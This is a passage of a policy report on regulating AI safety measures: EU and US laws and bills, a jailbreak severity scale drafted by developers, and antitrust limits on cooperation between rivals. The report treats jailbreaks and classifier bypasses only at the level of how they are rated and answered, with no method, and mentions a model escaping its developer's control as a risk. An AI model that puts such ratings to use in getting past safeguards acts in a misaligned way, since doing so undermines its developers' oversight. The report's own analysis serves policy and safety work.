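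The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering some side effects. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Article 55 sets evaluation, mitigation and reporting requirements for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. If steering made a model less likely to refuse questions about weapons, an evaluation of systemic risks should cover that change. A classifier that blocks biology students' harmless questions probably falls outside the article, because blocking them doesn't create a systemic risk.

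US federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, and Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Some states have binding laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The FRONTIER Act, one of two federal proposals for outside checks, would license competing organisations to verify developers' safety work. Two members of the House introduced it in July 2026. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, the bill's only standard is that developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't fix a testing method, so verifiers could measure side effects such as blocked homework questions, but this standard gives them little reason to.

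Anthropic's draft bill would require large developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If unlearning damaged a published model's knowledge of medicine, the government couldn't block the model on that basis, however many people relied on it. In early November the draft was still one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

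### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The most detailed attempt at a common standard is the jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving of experts' time |
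| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into an attack | Little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the multiple were four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 64 CJS-1 jailbreaks.

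Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero puts the jailbreak at CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

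The scale is meant to guide how quickly developers respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

All four criteria concern failures to block, and none measures the harm of blocking too much. Suppose two classifiers both stop a CJS-2 jailbreak, but the first blocks 1 in 10,000 harmless coding requests and the second blocks 1 in 100. The scale gives a developer no reason to prefer the first. Anthropic's rules also let a reviewer raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one but never lower it, so any use of this discretion increases urgency and probably leads to more blocking.

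The scale could still limit overblocking indirectly. The bypass in the Amazon report should score at or near zero for capability gain, because much less capable models could do what Fable 5 did there. An agreed rating of CJS-0 might have persuaded Anthropic and the government to leave the classifier unchanged, which would have spared users the extra false positives in coding.

Alongside the scale, Anthropic published lists of what Fable 5's security classifiers are meant to block and allow. The benign category includes debugging, log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware, and Anthropic says any blocks there are likely to be false positives. Outsiders can test the classifier against this list. Older models often refused to help with several of these tasks in the cyber-defence competition. Anthropic says it still blocks a large fraction of the dual-use requests it considers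 low-risk, as a safety margin, but it gives no figure.

Anthropic has also offered to let government partners test guardrails before release. It would give designated partners early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help. It would also share new safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks for independent testing. This is close to the outside check that a common procedure needs, but government security experts are likely to look mainly for dangerous requests that get through. They would have to test harmless requests as well to learn anything about false positives.

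### How courts treat cooperation between rivals

Any agreement among developers also has to comply with competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn the most blatant kinds, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases.

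A Section 1 case requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to hold back a safety measure runs little legal risk. It can follow the principle of conformity by raising its own threshold for acting or by imagining how the others would vote. A real vote is riskier because the developers who lose it have agreed to give up a choice they would otherwise have made.

Sharing test results is the legally safest form of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust concern if they designed the exchange properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques, but warns against discussing capabilities or release dates. Joint testing already has a precedent from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each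 ran their own evaluations on the other's public models.

The notice that developer A would send its rivals before a trial could contain both technical information, such as the measured effect of steering on refusals, and commercially sensitive information, such as the date A plans to change its product. A could send its rivals the results and give the date only to the auditor.

Sharing an auditor can also create antitrust risks. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly fed unpublished data on prices and occupancy into the same pricing software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court found an unlawful agreement plausible, partly because the hotels allegedly knew that their competitors also supplied data and largely followed the software's recommendations. In 2025 another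 appeals court ruled the other way in a similar case. Both cases concern prices, but an auditor that collected confidential results from five developers and told them all what to deploy might face a similar claim. The risk should be lower if the auditor only reports results and each developer decides for itself what to deploy.

Adopting a common standard is riskier than sharing results but often lawful. Felstead notes that the federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that standards organisations are judged under the rule of reason when they develop standards. Such an organisation could develop a test of side effects or a severity scale under this protection. The main danger is that a standard keeps competitors out of the market.

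Agreeing not to deploy something carries the most legal risk, because a court may see it as a restriction of output, which the per se rule ordinarily forbids. Sharing results helps each developer make a better choice, and a common standard can help customers compare products. But an agreement not to deploy takes an option away from customers, and its benefit depends on whether the developers were right about the danger.

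Felstead reaches this conclusion about agreements to pause model development, as in the coordinated pausing scheme. An agreement not to deploy a safety measure is somewhat different, because the model stays on sale. A court might treat it as a limit on product design, and courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. The developers would then have to defend the agreement under the rule of reason.

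That defence could also fail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on safety cooperation, and one expert argues that a Supreme Court decision about a society of engineers may prevent courts from accepting other benefits, such as safety, as an excuse for harming competition. If that is right, developers could defend a joint decision by showing that it made their products better for customers, but not by showing that it protected the public from attacks.

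Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because five developers that all lose customers to false positives would gain from jointly deciding that a strict guardrail was too uncertain to deploy. Outsiders might be unable to distinguish that decision from a sincere use of the principle of conformity.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action, citing these statements as evidence of an illegal agreement to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

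The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement and didn't just share an opinion. They may also struggle to show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would have had better search options without the deals. Legal 500's 8 November update reports no ruling in the AI case.

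### Proposals for legal protection

Companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear a lawsuit. Felstead suggests several ways to reduce that fear. Congress could amend the cooperative research statute, which currently excludes agreements that restrict output, to permit temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to specific dangers. It could also create an antitrust exemption modeled on a 2015 law that protects companies from antitrust liability when they share cyber threat information. Without new legislation, the antitrust agencies could issue guidelines, or companies could ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan through a procedure called a business review.

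In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes a defence that developers could raise in court if they had collaborated in good faith solely to address certain AI security risks. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* adds that the bill would cover limited joint delays or restrictions, with written notice to the Justice Department, and that courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the security risks.

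The bill might protect developers that shared information about how a steering measure affects refusals of dangerous requests. It is less clear that the bill would protect developers that compared how many harmless biology questions their classifiers blocked, because such blocking isn't a security risk. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had included the bill in an annual defence bill.

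The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have been slow to issue new guidance. According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026), they asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 without saying whether or when they would issue one. In September Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said it was considering updating its cyber guidance to cover AI. He also said that no AI company had asked to meet him about the matter, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

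Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, but OpenAI said it didn't need one for the talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, which matters when the technology changes quickly. But it commits only the agencies, and Mondaq points out that private plaintiffs and states could still sue, although courts might find the guidance persuasive. Guidance may therefore be enough for sharing test results, where the legal risk is already low. It would offer much less protection for an agreement not to deploy a measure, where developers need it most.

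Guidelines can also contain a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One proposal, which aicentral reports, would use a market share threshold of 25% for research collaborations. In the earlier example of five developers with equal shares, any two would hold 40% of the market, so no partnership among them would qualify for the safe harbour if the threshold applied to their combined share.

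### Whether cooperation protects incumbents

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the companies' request for an exemption "sure sounds like moat digging", meaning that the exemption would protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, similarly argued that calls for stricter safety could let the leading developers set rules for everyone else and keep their lead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

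A safety standard could have this effect even if the people who wrote it were sincere, because a company that helps set a threshold influences when a competitor's model may reach the market. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts warns that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

The severity scale gives reasons both for and against this worry. Its drafters aren't fully independent of one another, since Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic. Monitoring jailbreak reports around the clock would also cost a small developer proportionally more. But the scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds to what is already available, so a jailbreak of a model well behind the frontier should usually get a low rating, which puts most of the burden on the leading companies. The scale would favour them more if customers or regulators began requiring a formal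 rating for every model, even one that offered attackers nothing new.

Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety doesn't need an antitrust exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. This is a strong argument against a broad exemption, but it is less reassuring to a company deciding whether to cooperate, because the company could spend years and a great deal of money on a case it wins.

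### Who can enforce an agreement

The form of an arrangement determines who can enforce it and what happens to a developer that refuses to join.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | What happens to a developer that stays out | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Mainly customers and the public | It may face criticism | Low if each company decides alone |
| Contract | The companies that signed it | It remains free to deploy | High if the contract forbids deployment |
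| Shared auditor | The auditor, by reporting failures or withholding approval | It lacks approval, which matters if customers or governments require it | Uncertain if one company's failure binds the others |
| Law | Regulators and courts | It must comply if the law covers it | None for complying |

A voluntary promise can have some legal force if it is specific. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the FTC might act against a company that falsely told customers it tested every safety measure for side effects. A vague promise to act responsibly would be much harder to enforce.

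Developers can also make conditional promises. Anthropic wrote in an essay discussed by Lawfare that it expects it would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A similar promise could help when a guardrail works only if everyone adopts it, because no company would lose customers by adopting it alone. Companies would need a way to verify what rivals have deployed, and if they negotiate their promises together, a court may treat the result as an agreement.

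Companies that sign a contract can sue one another for breaking it, but courts won't enforce a contract that violates competition law. A contract to run a common test and publish the results is therefore more dependable than one that forbids deployment. A contract also can't bind a company that hasn't signed it.

An auditor's power depends on its contracts and on who relies on its approval, but its independence also matters. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

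A law can bind a developer that would never sign a contract, and companies that hold back a measure because the law requires it don't violate competition law. But lawmakers usually exempt some companies. Anthropic's framework, the basis for its draft bill, covers only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Smaller developers could still deploy a harmful measure. A US law would also be hard to enforce against a foreign company that publishes its model's weights.
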